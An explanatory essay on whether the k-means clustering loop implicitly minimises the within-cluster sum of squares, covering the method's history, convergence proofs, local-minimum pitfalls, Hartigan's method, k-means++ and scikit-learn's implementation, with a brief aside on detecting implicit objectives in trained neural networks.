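# Does k-means clustering optimise an objective? Implicit objectives in learning algorithms

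## What k-means does and why its objective is in question

Clustering sorts data into groups of similar items without using labelled examples. A hospital might cluster its patients to see which kinds of patient respond to which treatment. MIT's *Clustering* (2024), a chapter of machine learning lecture notes, informally describes a cluster as a set of points that lie near each other and far from the other clusters. To measure nearness, one has to represent each item as a point in space, with one coordinate per measurement. MMiDS Textbook's *Clustering*, part of an online data science course, represents each penguin in a dataset as a point with four coordinates (bill length, bill depth, flipper length and body mass).

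K-means is one of the simplest and most common clustering methods. The user picks the number of clusters, k, in advance. The procedure then keeps k cluster centres, which are points in the same space as the data, each standing for one cluster, and it alternates between two steps:

```
choose k starting centres
repeat
    assignment step:  give each point the label of its nearest centre
    mean step:        move each centre to the mean of the points with its label
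until no label changes
```

The five lines above are the whole method, except that a working program also needs rules for ties and for centres that lose all their points. *Modified K-means Algorithm with Local Optimality Guarantees* (Li, Metel and Takeda, 2025) assigns a tied point to the lowest-numbered of its nearest centres and updates only the centres that still have points.

K-means can split the numbers 1, 2, 3, 10, 11 and 12 into k = 2 groups, starting with centres at 1 and 2. In the first assignment step, only the point 1 goes to the centre at 1, because the other five are nearer to 2. The mean step leaves one centre at 1 and moves the other to 7.6. The points 2 and 3 are now nearer to 1 than to 7.6, so they switch groups, and the centres move to 2 and 11. The next assignment step changes no labels, so the procedure stops with the groups {1, 2, 3} and {10, 11, 12}.

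An observer could keep a tally during this run by squaring each point's distance to its centre and adding up the results. The tally would stand at 89.2 after the first round and at 4 after the second. This total is the within-cluster sum of squares, or k-means cost. For clusters $S_1, \ldots, S_k$ with centres $c_1, \ldots, c_k$ it is

$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \sum_{x \in S_j} \lVert x - c_j \rVert^2 .$$

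Neither step ever raises W, whatever the data and whatever the starting centres. Yet W appears nowhere in the pseudocode.

### Explicit and implicit objectives

An objective is a function that scores possible outcomes. Here the outcomes are groupings of the data, the score is W, and lower is better. A procedure optimises an objective if it moves towards outcomes with better scores, even if it never reaches the best one.

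An objective is explicit when the procedure computes or stores it while running and uses it to choose between options. For example, a chess program has an explicit objective if it scores each position it could reach and plays the move that leads to the highest score. An objective is implicit when the procedure's steps reliably improve it even though the procedure never computes it. By these definitions, W is an implicit objective of the k-means loop.

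The loop does contain scores, since the assignment step measures the distance from each point to every centre and picks the smallest. But each of these comparisons concerns a single point, and nothing in the loop compares one grouping of the data with another. The mean step makes no comparisons. It moves each centre to the average of the points assigned to it, regardless of where the centre was before.

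The MMiDS Textbook's Python function for the assignment step adds up the squared distances and stores the total as G, but it returns only the labels and discards G. Deleting the line that computes G would leave the clusters unchanged. In a later exercise, the reader changes the program so that it stops once the improvement in G becomes small. G then determines when the program stops, but it is still not used to assign points or place centres.

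Software that runs the k-means loop often also uses the total, W, to choose between runs. Because the final clusters depend on the starting centres, MIT suggests running the procedure several times from different random starts and keeping the clustering with the lowest W. W is then an explicit objective of the outer program, which uses it to select a result, but it stays implicit inside each run. EPFL's *k-means*, a course page from the Swiss technical university, notes that the Python library scikit-learn displays W as `inertia_`. Displaying W at the end of a run does not affect the clustering.

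### The k-means problem and the k-means algorithm

Part of the difficulty is that "k-means" names both a problem and an algorithm. The k-means problem is to find, among all the ways to divide a set of points into k clusters, the one with the smallest within-cluster sum of squares. This defines the best grouping without specifying how to find it. The k-means algorithm is the loop, whose instructions include no criterion for which grouping is best. MIT warns its students not to confuse the two, but then, like most textbooks, describes the algorithm's goal as making the variance within clusters small.

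In practice, the k-means loop is only one of many methods for minimising the k-means cost. MIT works through another, gradient descent, which moves the centres a little at a time down the slope of the cost. *Origins and extensions of the k-means algorithm in cluster analysis* (Bock, 2008) lists several more, including integer programming and branch-and-bound search, some of which find the exact minimum. Li and colleagues point out that dynamic programming solves the problem exactly in a reasonable time when the data lie on a line. In general the problem is NP-hard, even for two clusters, which means that no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the size of the data. The k-means loop is fast because it does not have to find the best grouping, and it can stop at one that is far from the best.

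The question "does k-means optimise an objective?" is trivial if "k-means" means the problem, because the objective is part of the problem's definition. The question is substantive only if it is about the loop. From here on, "k-means" means the loop, also called Lloyd's algorithm.

### Who began from the objective

Although the k-means loop works without a score, the historical record mostly suggests that the sum-of-squares objective came before it.

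The k-means objective is older than the loop. Bock, a statistician who traced the method's origins, finds the objective first in Dalenius's 1950 work on sampling. Dalenius wanted to estimate an average, such as the mean income in a city, by dividing the income range into k bands and drawing people from each band in proportion to its size. The variance of the estimate is the within-band sum of squares divided by the sample size, so the best bands minimise that sum. Dalenius found them with a different procedure from the k-means loop. He guessed the first band's centre, computed the boundary it implied, then computed the next centre from that boundary, and so on up the range. He adjusted the first guess until the last band came out right.

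The Polish mathematician Hugo Steinhaus described the k-means loop in 1956. By Bock's account, he started from mechanics and asked how to divide a solid body of uneven density into k parts so that the sum of the parts' moments of inertia, each about its own point, is as small as possible. A moment of inertia about a point is mass times squared distance, summed over the body, so this is the within-cluster sum of squares for a continuous body instead of a set of data points. Steinhaus presented the alternating procedure as a way to reduce that sum, and he also discussed whether a minimum exists and is unique. His four-page paper appeared in French in the bulletin of the Polish Academy of Sciences. Laurent Duval, who transcribed it, thinks in *Hugo Steinhaus, or K-means clustering in French* (2015) that fewer people read it because of the language and the inaccessible journal.

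Stuart Lloyd, at Bell Laboratories, arrived at the loop through telephone engineering. His draft has the log date 31 July 1957, but it was published only 25 years later, as Lloyd (1982), *Least Squares Quantization in PCM*. In pulse-code modulation (PCM), a transmitter measures a signal's voltage at regular intervals and sends only the label of the range containing each measurement. The receiver replaces each label with one fixed voltage for that range, which introduces an error. Lloyd set out to choose the ranges and fixed voltages to minimise the average squared error, or noise power.

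Lloyd's method does not need to compute the objective because he had already done the minimising on paper, once for each half of the problem. He first held the ranges fixed and found that the best voltage for each range is its centre of mass, a classical result from mechanics. He then held the voltages fixed and found that each boundary should lie midway between neighbouring voltages. After deriving both conditions, he proposed imposing them in turn as "Method I", a trial-and-error method that the derivations "suggest". The machine only has to compute averages and midpoints, and in this one-dimensional version even the assignment step needs no comparison of distances.

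Bock observes that Lloyd's "Method II" is the same as Dalenius's procedure. Lloyd's paper thus derived two quite different algorithms from one objective. In a 1981 note, Lloyd attributed the long delay in publication mainly to his colleagues never finishing the numerical tables.

The origin of Edward Forgy's version is less clear. Bock credits him, with the date 1965, as the first to propose the loop for a finite set of data points, but adds that the published abstract of Forgy's talk does not mention the algorithm. Knowledge of it comes from other people, chiefly James MacQueen. MacQueen (1967), in *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, writes that Forgy and Robert Jennrich had each "noticed" the method independently and told him of it in about 1963. MacQueen presents it as a way to obtain partitions with low within-class variance, his term for the sum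 of squares expressed as an average. Forgy and Jennrich are the only two who might have started from the procedure, having simply seen that re-sorting points by their nearest mean gives tidy groups. MacQueen's second-hand account does not settle whether they did or whether they too were thinking of variance.

MacQueen coined the name "k-means", though for a different procedure. His version goes through the data once. It starts with k groups of one point each, adds each new point to the group with the nearest mean, and updates that mean immediately, without reassigning earlier points. He says he devised it while trying to find a feasible way to compute the partition with the least variance. The motivation was a communication problem in which one person sees a random point and can send another only one of k messages about it, with a loss proportional to the squared error of the receiver's guess.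 This is close to Lloyd's problem, but in any number of dimensions.

The one-pass procedure lowers the objective less reliably than the loop does. If a group's mean is already at the true centre of its region, the next point will almost always move it away and raise the variance slightly. MacQueen therefore could not show that every step lowers the variance. He showed that the expected variance after each step exceeds the current value by at most a small amount, and that these amounts have a finite sum, so the variance converges with probability one. He claimed only that it "tends to be low". For the Forgy–Jennrich loop, he gave the stronger argument that variance falls from each partition to the next until the procedure stops.

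Steinhaus, Lloyd and MacQueen all began from the sum of squares, W, and worked towards a procedure. W can be implicit in the running program even if its designers had it explicitly in mind. Their purpose is still weak evidence about what the loop does, because an inventor can aim to improve one quantity and build something that improves another, or nothing in particular. The evidence that connects the loop to W is the proof that neither step increases it. The purpose of the method has also changed with use. *Quantization/Clustering* (2018) notes that k-means began as a quantisation method, meant to compress a distribution into k representative points, while most people now use it to find groups. MacQueen was already using it that way in 1967. When he applied his program to colleges, words and documents, he aimed to give an investigator "reasonably good similarity groups", and he judged them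 partly by whether they made sense. One group of colleges, for example, contained Reed, Swarthmore, Antioch, Oberlin and Bryn Mawr.

### The same gap in trained models

Training adjusts a neural network to improve a training objective, such as accuracy at predicting text, and the finished network may carry out some optimisation of its own when it runs. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) reserves the word "optimiser" for systems whose objective is "explicitly represented within the system", so an inspector who follows this definition will look for a stored score. In a network that worked as k-means does, the inspector could find centres, distances and averages and still miss the objective, which exists only in the effect of the update steps on the sum of squares. *Transformer Circuits Can Realize Clustering Algorithms* (Clarkson, Horesh et al., 2025) presents a transformer,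 the type of network behind current language models, that uses only the standard components, and proves that it carries out Lloyd's algorithm exactly. The algorithm never needs the sum of squares, so a network that implements it doesn't need to represent that sum either. An inspector would have to work out which quantity the steps improve, as would someone new to clustering who had only the pseudocode.

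## How each step of k-means lowers the sum of squares

The proof that neither step of k-means can raise W is short, and it treats W as a function of two inputs. One is the assignment, which gives each point $x_i$ a label $a_i$ between 1 and k. The other is the list of centres $c_1, \ldots, c_k$. For N points,

$$W(a, c) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert x_i - c_{a_i} \rVert^2 .$$

This is the same within-cluster sum of squares as before, added up point by point instead of cluster by cluster. It is defined for any labels and centres, so we can compute it even halfway through a round, when the labels are new but the centres are still old. The assignment step changes only the labels $a$, and the mean step changes only the centres $c$.

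### The assignment step

While the centres stay fixed, each point contributes one term to the sum, and its label affects only that term. The sum is therefore smallest when every point has the label of its nearest centre. If a point switches from a centre at distance 5 to one at distance 3, the sum falls by 25 − 9 = 16, while points that keep their labels leave it unchanged.

The loop can minimise a total over all the points without computing it because each point's label can be chosen independently of the others. If every cluster had to contain the same number of points, assigning one point to its nearest centre could force another away from its own, and a program would have to weigh the two against each other. This step doesn't need squared distances, because the nearest centre by distance is also the nearest by squared distance. The code in the MMiDS Textbook compares plain distances.

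### The mean step

The squares do matter in the mean step. Suppose a cluster S contains n points with mean m, and let c be any point at all. Then

$$\sum_{x \in S} \lVert x - c \rVert^2 = \sum_{x \in S} \lVert x - m \rVert^2 + n \lVert c - m \rVert^2 .$$

This follows from writing $x - c$ as $(x - m) + (m - c)$ and expanding the square. The cross term, $2(m - c) \cdot \sum (x - m)$, is zero because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The two remaining terms are the ones on the right.

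Only the last term depends on c, and it is zero only when c equals m. Moving a centre to the mean of its points therefore lowers the sum of squares by exactly n times the squared distance the centre moves. Levine, in *Week 8*, lecture notes on clustering, finds the same minimum by setting the derivative of the sum of squares to zero, but the identity also gives the size of the drop.

Levine also writes the sum of squares without centres, by adding up the squared distances between every pair of points in a cluster, dividing by the number of points in that cluster, and summing the results over all clusters. This total equals W when every centre is at its cluster's mean. Levine uses this pairwise version to define a good clustering and introduces the centres afterwards to save computation. The k-means loop lowers the pairwise total from one round to the next, even though it never measures the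 distance between two data points.

### Six points, worked through

Take the points 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 and 12, with starting centres at 0 and 1.

| Step | Centres after the step | Groups after the step | Cost W |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assignment step | 0 and 1 | {0} and {1, 2, 10, 11, 12} | 303 |
| First mean step | 0 and 7.2 | {0} and {1, 2, 10, 11, 12} | 110.8 |
| Second assignment step | 0 and 7.2 | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} | 50.32 |
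| Second mean step | 1 and 11 | {0, 1, 2} and {10, 11, 12} | 4 |

The identity accounts for the drop in cost in both mean steps. In the first, a centre with five points moves 6.2 units, and the cost falls from 303 to 110.8, a drop of 5 × 6.2² = 192.2. In the second, both centres have three points. One moves 1 unit and the other moves 3.8 units, so the cost falls by 3 × 1² + 3 × 3.8² = 46.32.

The drop in between comes from the points 1 and 2. The squared distance from 1 to its centre falls from 38.44 to 1, and the squared distance from 2 to its centre falls from 27.04 to 4, which lowers the sum of squares by 60.48. A third assignment step changes no labels, so the loop stops. The pairwise formula gives the same final sum of squares. In the group {0, 1, 2}, the squared distances between pairs are 1, 1 and 4, which add up to 6, and dividing by three gives 2. The other group also gives 2, so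 the total is 4.

### Why the loop has to stop

K-means stops because the number of possible assignments is finite. There are $k^N$ ways to give N points k labels, or 64 in the example. Without this limit, the sum of squares could keep falling forever by smaller and smaller amounts.

After a mean step, the cost depends only on the labels, because the labels fix the means. If the next round moves even one point to a strictly nearer centre, that round ends with a lower cost than the round before. Since the cost never rises again, the loop cannot return to an earlier assignment, so it must eventually reach a round in which no label changes.

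A point equally close to two centres can change its label without changing the sum of squares, so k-means needs a rule for ties. If ties always go to the lowest-numbered centre, each such switch lowers the sum of the labels, so these switches cannot lead back to an earlier assignment. A program that broke ties at random could keep relabelling points forever if two centres were in the same place.

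$k^N$ is useless as an estimate of running time, and the documentation for scikit-learn's *KMeans* describes k-means as one of the fastest clustering algorithms in practice. The proof also doesn't establish how good the final grouping is, which in some cases is not even a local minimum of the sum of squares.

### Alternating minimisation

K-means is an example of a general technique called alternating minimisation, which minimises a function of two inputs by finding the best value of the first while the second is fixed, then the best value of the second while the first is fixed, and repeating. Ren and MacKay present k-means this way in *CSC 411 Lecture 15*, slides from a University of Toronto course, and call the technique coordinate descent. Similarly, a walker could descend into a valley by walking north–south to the lowest point on that line, then east–west to the lowest point on the new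 line, and so on.

The technique suits k-means because the whole problem is NP-hard, but each half has an exact solution that is easy to compute, as Lloyd had found.

### K-means as gradient descent and as Newton's method

A second way to analyse the loop removes the labels from the picture. Let $E(c)$ be half the cost when every point has the label of its nearest centre, so that E depends only on where the centres are. The half makes the derivatives tidier. If cluster j has $n_j$ points with mean $m_j$, the slope of E with respect to centre j is

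$$\nabla_{c_j} E = n_j \, (c_j - m_j).$$

Gradient descent moves each centre against this slope, by the size of the slope times a learning rate. Bottou and Bengio (1995), in *Convergence Properties of the K-Means Algorithms*, pointed out that a learning rate of $1/n_j$ for centre j cancels the $n_j$ in the slope and moves the centre exactly to the mean of its points. The mean step is therefore a gradient step with a separate learning rate for each centre.

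They also showed that these learning rates are the ones Newton's method would choose. Newton's method divides the slope by the curvature (the rate at which the slope changes), which takes it to the minimum of a quadratic function in one step. As long as no labels change, E is quadratic and its curvature in the direction of centre j is $n_j$. In the first mean step of the example, the slope for the second centre is 5 × (1 − 7.2) = −31 and the curvature is 5, so the Newton step moves the centre 6.2 to the right, from 1 to 7.2. K-means makes the same move without computing the slope or the curvature, because dividing by the number of points to find the average has the same effect as dividing by the curvature.

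Newton's method can overshoot and increase the value of most functions, but Bottou and Bengio's proof shows why it cannot do so here. Each assignment of labels defines a quadratic bowl, which is half the sum of squared distances from the points to their assigned centres as the centres move and the labels stay fixed. E at any position of the centres is the height of the lowest bowl there, because assigning each point to its nearest centre minimises this sum. The bowl for the current labels touches E at the current centres and lies on or above it everywhere else. The mean step moves the centres to the bottom of that bowl. E at the new position is at most the bowl's height there, which is at most E at the old position.

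Bottou and Bengio also compared k-means, which takes Newton steps, with ordinary gradient descent. They clustered 150 iris flowers, each with four measurements, around six centres, and ran each algorithm from 20 random starts. All 20 k-means runs converged before the fifteenth pass through the data. Gradient descent converged poorly, even with the best learning-rate schedule they could find. This is a single comparison on a small dataset, but we would expect the result from the algebra, because once the labels are final, k-means needs only one more step to reach the minimum sum of squares for those labels.

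The gradient reading raises a difficulty that the alternating one avoids, because moving a centre also moves the boundaries between clusters, which the slope formula seems to ignore. Dasgupta, Mahajan and So (2022), in *Convergence of online k-means*, derived the slope for data from a continuous distribution, where points lie all along the boundaries. A point on a boundary is equally far from the centres on either side, so reassigning it does not change the cost to first order. The formula has the same form as before, with the cluster's share of the probability in place of $n_j$, provided no two centres coincide. They describe Lloyd's algorithm as preconditioned gradient descent, meaning that the slope is rescaled before each step.

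### One point at a time

The gradient reading also explains MacQueen's original procedure, which updates a mean as soon as each new point arrives. If a new point x is nearest to centre j, and $n_j$ counts the points that the group has received so far, including x, the update is

$$c_j \leftarrow c_j + \frac{1}{n_j} (x - c_j).$$

Bottou and Bengio derived this rule as online gradient descent on E, again with a learning rate of $1/n_j$. Others would call it stochastic gradient descent, in which each step estimates the slope of E from one randomly drawn data point instead of the whole dataset. A single point gives a poor estimate, and as MacQueen knew, a single update can raise E. But the estimates averaged over all the points that might arrive in cluster j give $m_j - c_j$, which points from the centre to the cluster's mean, a direction in which E decreases.

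Suppose the six points arrive in the order 0, 1, 2, 10, 11, 12, and the first two are the starting groups. The second mean moves from 1 to 1.5, then to 4.33, 6 and 7.2, while the first stays at 0. After one pass, the centres are the same as those from the first round of the k-means loop. MacQueen's program then reassigned each point to the nearest final mean, which would put 1 and 2 in the same group as 0.

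However, the mean of 7.2 still includes the points 1 and 2, and would continue to include them if more data arrived. Each centre is the mean of every point ever assigned to it, including many that now belong to other clusters. Dasgupta and colleagues identify this as the main difference from Lloyd's algorithm, and it also makes the procedure hard to analyse. They proved that a broad family of online k-means algorithms converges to places where the slope of the cost is zero, provided that a centre far from its cluster's mean keeps receiving updates at a reasonable rate. They could not establish whether the $1/n_j$ rule meets this condition, so they proved convergence for a modified version instead.

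MacQueen's theorem guarantees that the cost converges, but not that the centres stop moving. With two centres and data spread evenly over a disc, the centres end up opposite each other at a fixed distance from the middle, and every such pair has the same cost. MacQueen could not rule out the "interesting possibility" that they drift around the disc forever. W is an implicit objective in a weaker sense in the one-point version than in the loop, because the one-point updates lower W on average and in the long run but not at every step.

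### Where the cost appears in working code

Scikit-learn's implementation of k-means does compute the cost, under the name inertia, so it is possible to check what the program uses it for.

The assignment step in scikit-learn's *_k_means_lloyd.pyx* doesn't compute full distances. The squared distance from x to c expands to $\lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\,x \cdot c + \lVert c \rVert^2$. The first term is the same for every centre, so the program leaves it out and compares the rest. For the point 10 and the centres 0 and 7.2, it compares 0 with −92.16, where the squared distances are 100 and 7.84. Adding up the smallest value for each point would give W minus a constant, which would rank groupings exactly as W does, but the program never computes this sum. Instead, it adds the coordinates of each point to a running sum for its cluster, then divides by the number of points in the cluster to get the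 new mean.

In practice, a centre sometimes ends up with no points. A function in scikit-learn's *_k_means_common.pyx* then finds the point farthest from its own centre and moves it to the empty cluster. The two-part proof doesn't cover this third kind of step, but it cannot raise W either, because the point's squared distance to its old centre drops out of the sum and its distance to its new centre is zero. The function chooses the point by comparing individual contributions to W, but it never compares one total with another.

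The library's main k-means file, *K-means clustering*, contains the stopping rule. After each round, the program stops if no label has changed, or if the squared distances that the centres moved add up to less than a tolerance. Otherwise it continues, up to a default limit of 300 rounds. During the loop, it computes the cost only to print it, and only if the user has asked for progress messages.

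The sum of squared movements is still closely related to W. By the identity, a mean step lowers W by the squared movement of each centre times its number of points, summed over the centres. The stopping rule leaves out the numbers of points, so a tiny shift in a centre with a million points may end the run even though W is still falling noticeably. An older documentation page, scikit-learn's *sklearn.cluster.KMeans*, described the tolerance as relative to inertia, which would lead a reader to conclude that the program tracks its objective, but the current code does not do so.

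Rounding can also keep the loop from stopping, because the proof that it stops assumes exact arithmetic. The GitHub bug report *locally failing kmeans convergence test (WSL)* discusses a run with the tolerance set to zero. The inertia stayed essentially the same after round 50, but the run still failed the convergence test, apparently because of rounding errors in the centres' movements. The source file's documentation now advises against a tolerance of zero.

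After the loop ends, the program computes the inertia once and returns it with the clustering. If the user requests several runs, the program keeps the clustering with the lowest inertia, which makes W an explicit objective of the outer program. The default is now a single run, so there is usually nothing to compare. EPFL's course page still gives several runs as the default, which was true of older versions.

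A default run does use the inertia before the loop begins, to choose the starting centres. The method, k-means++, picks data points at random, with probabilities that depend on how much each point contributes to the inertia. It tries several candidates for each centre and keeps the best. The library's class for very large datasets, `MiniBatchKMeans`, also uses the inertia to decide when to stop. It updates the centres from small batches of points, much as MacQueen's procedure does from single points, and by default it stops after ten batches in a row without an improvement in a smoothed version of the inertia.

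In a default run, nothing in the standard loop depends on the inertia. Without it, the loop would still produce the same clusters in the same number of rounds, but the program could not choose between several runs. Someone who found the inertia function in the library could easily think, wrongly, that it guides the clustering.

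## Where k-means stops and how far that is from the minimum

The two-part proof shows only that k-means never raises the within-cluster sum of squares, W. People often confuse this with the claims that k-means ends at a local minimum of W or at the global minimum, the best possible grouping. K-means often misses the global minimum, and whether it reaches a local one depends on what counts as a small change to a grouping.

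### Where neither step helps

When the loop stops, the labels and centres are each the best choice given the other. Li and colleagues call this a partial optimum. Neither step alone can lower W from there, but changing labels and centres together might. A walker trying to go downhill by moving only north–south or east–west can get stuck in the same way, where the ground rises in all four directions but falls along a diagonal.

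Li and colleagues give an example with the points −4, −2, 0, 1.5 and 2.5 and starting centres at 0 and 2.5. The first round produces the groups {−4, −2, 0} and {1.5, 2.5}, with means at −2 and 2. The point 0 is now equally far from both centres, so the tie rule keeps it in its current group and the loop stops with W at 8.5. Moving 0 to the other group would lower W to about 5.17, the global minimum for these points.

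Moving both centres just 0.1 to the left lowers W to 7.75 here, because 0 is then nearer to the right-hand centre. Breaking ties in favour of the higher-numbered centre would take this run to the minimum, but the run would get stuck again if the two starting centres swapped numbers.

The belief that k-means always ends at a local minimum dates from at least the 1980s, and people usually cite a 1984 paper by Selim and Ismail for it. Li and colleagues found that Selim and Ismail proved only that the loop stops after finitely many rounds. Selim and Ismail let a point belong partly to several clusters, with shares that add up to one, and treated W as a function of these shares with every centre at its best position. For fixed centres, W changes in a straight line as the shares change. With the best centres for each set of shares, W is the lowest of many such lines, so it is concave, meaning that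 it can bend downwards but never upwards.

Selim and Ismail proved this, but their Lemma 7 uses a test for local minima that holds in general only for convex functions, which bend upwards. A convex function is at its lowest wherever it is level, but a concave function may be at its highest there. In the five-point example, W is level at first as a share of the point 0 moves to the right-hand group. It then falls to 7.7 when half the point has moved, and to 5.17 when all of it has.

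### Two notions of a local minimum

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of local minimum. A grouping is a continuous local minimum if no sufficiently small shift of shares lowers W. It is a discrete local minimum if moving one whole point to another cluster and recomputing the means never lowers W. With N points and k clusters, there are N(k − 1) such moves to check.

Every discrete local minimum is also a continuous one, but a continuous local minimum need not be a discrete one, even without a tie. If the point at 0 is moved to −0.1 and the first centre starts there too, k-means stops at the same groups, with W at about 8.11. The point at −0.1 is now strictly nearer to its own centre, and reassigning a small share of it raises W, but reassigning the whole point lowers W to 5.44.

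Li and colleagues proved that k-means reaches a continuous local minimum whenever it stops with no ties and no empty clusters. Their fix adds a check after the loop stops. One version looks for a tied point, moves it to another of its nearest centres, and restarts the loop. Another, D-LO, calculates the change in W for each possible single-point move, makes the first move that lowers W, and restarts. A variant of D-LO makes the move that lowers W most.

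On artificial data with whole-number coordinates, where ties are common, k-means often stopped short of a continuous local minimum, especially with few dimensions and many clusters. On five real datasets, the tie check never improved the result. D-LO lowered the average W in nearly every real-data comparison, by anything from a negligible amount to more than half. The five-point example refutes the general claim, but the more common problem in practice is that k-means stops when moving a whole point to another cluster would still lower W.

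### Hartigan's method

A method that Hartigan published in 1975 consists entirely of single-point moves. Suppose a point is at distance $d_a$ from the mean of its own cluster, which has $n_a$ points, and at distance $d_b$ from the mean of another, which has $n_b$. Moving it lowers W by

$$\frac{n_a}{n_a - 1}\, d_a^2 \;-\; \frac{n_b}{n_b + 1}\, d_b^2 ,$$

and Hartigan's method makes the move if this number is positive. K-means compares only $d_a$ with $d_b$. The two fractions account for the means shifting when the point leaves one cluster and joins the other. For the point 0 in the five-point example, both squared distances are 4, so the drop is 6 − 2.67 = 3.33, which is the difference between 8.5 and 5.17.

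The Hartigan-Wong method stops only at discrete local minima. *Worst-Case and Smoothed Analysis of the Hartigan-Wong Method for k-Means Clustering* (2023) proves that it also never empties a cluster. A cluster's only point is already at the cluster's mean, so moving it to another cluster cannot lower the objective.

Both D-LO and Hartigan's method choose between moves by computing how much each would change W, which makes W an explicit objective. Neither has to compute the total, because groupings reached from the same starting point rank in the same order by change in W as by W itself.

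Hartigan's fractions matter most when the data have many noisy coordinates. In *The Catastrophic Failure of The k-Means Algorithm in High Dimensions*, Lederman, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2026) studied two clusters whose points scatter widely around their true centres. Each point pulls the mean of its current cluster towards itself. In a cluster of n points, this multiplies the noise part of the point's expected squared distance to that mean by 1 − 1/n. For the mean of another cluster of n points, the factor is 1 + 1/n. Hartigan's fractions cancel both factors exactly. Without them, if there are enough coordinates, random variation averages out and the small difference between the factors keeps the point where it is, even if it is the only point in the wrong cluster.

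Lederman and colleagues proved that if the noise is strong and the number of coordinates is large compared with the cube of the number of points, then with high probability almost every partition of the data is a stopping point for k-means. When k-means starts from one of these partitions, it returns that partition unchanged. With enough coordinates, Hartigan's method has no wrong stopping points in this setting, again with high probability, so the data contain enough information to find the clusters. The proofs cover only two clusters, but the experiments showed the same pattern with five and ten.

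In *An effective variant of the Hartigan k-means algorithm*, Clément and Steinerberger (2026) suggest that Lloyd's loop is still much more common than Hartigan's method because it is simple, taught first, and easy to use in software. The `kmeans` function in R, however, uses a version of Hartigan's method.

### Finding the global minimum

People called the k-means problem NP-hard for years before anyone had a valid proof. *On the Complexity of Minimum Sum-of-Squares Clustering* (Aloise and Hansen, 2007) traced the confusion and showed that a proof published in 2004 was wrong. *NP-hardness of Euclidean sum-of-squares clustering* (Aloise, Deshpande and Hansen, 2009) gave a short proof to replace it.

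Hardness does not by itself show that k-means can miss the minimum, because it concerns only fast methods and k-means is not always fast. An example with four points at the corners of a rectangle 10 units wide and 1 unit high does show this. The best two clusters are the left pair and the right pair, with W equal to 1. But if both starting centres are on the left side, the first assignment step separates the top pair from the bottom pair. The centres then move to the middles of the long sides, and the loop stops with W at 100. No point is ever equally distant from both centres, so ties play no part. Widening the rectangle makes the ratio of the final W to the minimum as large as one likes.

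With two corners picked at random as starting centres, this happens a third of the time. Arthur and Vassilvitskii (2006) note in *k-means++* that for some datasets a random start is very likely to lead to an arbitrarily bad result. Their starting rule, also called k-means++ and the basis of scikit-learn's default, picks the first centre uniformly from the data points. It then picks each further centre with probability proportional to a point's squared distance from the nearest centre already chosen. In the rectangle, the three remaining corners have weights 1, 100 and 101, so the chance of a bad start falls to one in 202.

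Arthur and Vassilvitskii proved that, for any data,

$$\mathbb{E}[W] \le 8(\ln k + 2)\, W_{\min},$$

where $\mathbb{E}[W]$ is the average over the random choices and $W_{\min}$ is the global minimum. The proof looks at the clusters of the best grouping one at a time. If a centre is a uniformly random member of one of these clusters, that cluster's expected cost is exactly twice its minimum, by the same identity that gives the drop in the mean step. If the weighted rule picks the centre from that cluster, the expected cost is at most eight times the minimum. The logarithm comes from clusters that receive no centre at all.

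For ten clusters, the k-means++ bound is about 34 times the minimum, which would be a poor result in practice. Arthur and Vassilvitskii also constructed data on which the starting rule alone gives a result close to 2 ln k times the minimum, so a better analysis could not remove the logarithm from its guarantee. Choo, Grunau and colleagues (2020), in *k-means++: few more steps yield constant approximation*, reduced the bound to a constant factor by adding a small number of local search steps after the starting rule.

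The k-means++ guarantee holds for the starting centres, before the loop runs. The proof uses only one property of the loop, which is that it cannot increase W. Without the k-means++ starting rule, k-means has no such guarantee.

In Arthur and Vassilvitskii's experiments, k-means++ did far better than its guarantee. One artificial dataset had 10,000 points in 25 well-separated clusters. Over 20 runs with k = 25, their error measure averaged 48,050 from random starts and 15.8 from k-means++ starts. Even the best random start ended at 25,735. Random starting centres tend to leave some true clusters without a centre, so one centre has to cover two clusters. The k-means loop cannot fix this because it cannot move a spare centre across the gap from another part of the data.

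### How many rounds it takes

The loop can also take an extremely long time to stop. Vattani's *k-means requires exponentially many iterations even in the plane* (2008) constructs sets of n points in two dimensions for which the number of rounds grows exponentially with n. Each set is a chain of small groups of points, on increasingly large scales, and each group has its own centres. Whenever one group settles, two points from the next larger group temporarily join it, which shifts a centre and resets the smaller group to its initial state. Each group resets the one below it twice before settling, so each group added to the chain roughly doubles the number of times the smallest group restarts. W falls in every round, but sometimes by a tiny amount.

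The points in such data must be placed precisely. Vattani cites earlier work showing that moving every point slightly at random gives a much smaller upper bound on the expected number of rounds. In Li and colleagues' experiments on real data, k-means stopped after an average of 4 to 86 rounds.

### Typical gaps and the effect of the start

The percentages below compare the starting rule with the single-point moves, using Li and colleagues' averages over 20 runs. Each percentage is how far a method's average W lies above the lowest W that any method reached on the same data. The true minimum may be lower, in which case the gaps to it are larger.

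| Data and number of clusters | K-means, random start | K-means, k-means++ start | D-LO, random start | D-LO, k-means++ start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,497 wines, k = 5 | 0.005% | 4.4% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 150 irises, k = 10 | 22% | 14% | 18% | 11% |
| 150 irises, k = 50 | 72% | 27% | 41% | 6% |
| 2,000 news articles, k = 10 | 47% | 12% | 2% | 2% |
| 2,000 news articles, k = 50 | 88% | 13% | 3% | 1% |

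On the wines, almost any start leads to nearly the same objective value. K-means++ even did worse there, apparently because a few of its runs ended in poor solutions, which D-LO corrected. On the news articles, a better start removes most of the gap for k-means but makes little difference once the program can also move single points. Those moves are slow, though. With 50 clusters and random starts, a D-LO run on the articles averaged 314 seconds, compared with under 3 for k-means.

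Restarting k-means many times has limited benefit. *HG-means* (2018) describes an algorithm that combines and improves earlier solutions. In the paper's experiments, 5,000 runs of k-means or k-means++ did not match that algorithm's results.

With a fixed tie rule, the start fully determines the result because the loop itself has no randomness. The number of different results that the starts lead to varies. In the five-point example, two data points can be picked as starting centres in ten ways. If the left-hand centre always has the lower number, six of these starts end at the minimum and four at 8.5.

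The type of start also affects the W that k-means reaches. For the irises with k = 10, Clément and Steinerberger report an average W of 55.61 for k-means and 29.86 for Hartigan's method over 500 runs. Li and colleagues drew their starting centres from the data points, and their average for k-means was only 31.55. Clément and Steinerberger's pseudocode starts from clusters instead of centres. If they filled those clusters at random, all the centres would start near the middle of the data, which may explain most of the difference between the two k-means averages. Their comparison would then overstate Hartigan's advantage over k-means with an ordinary start.

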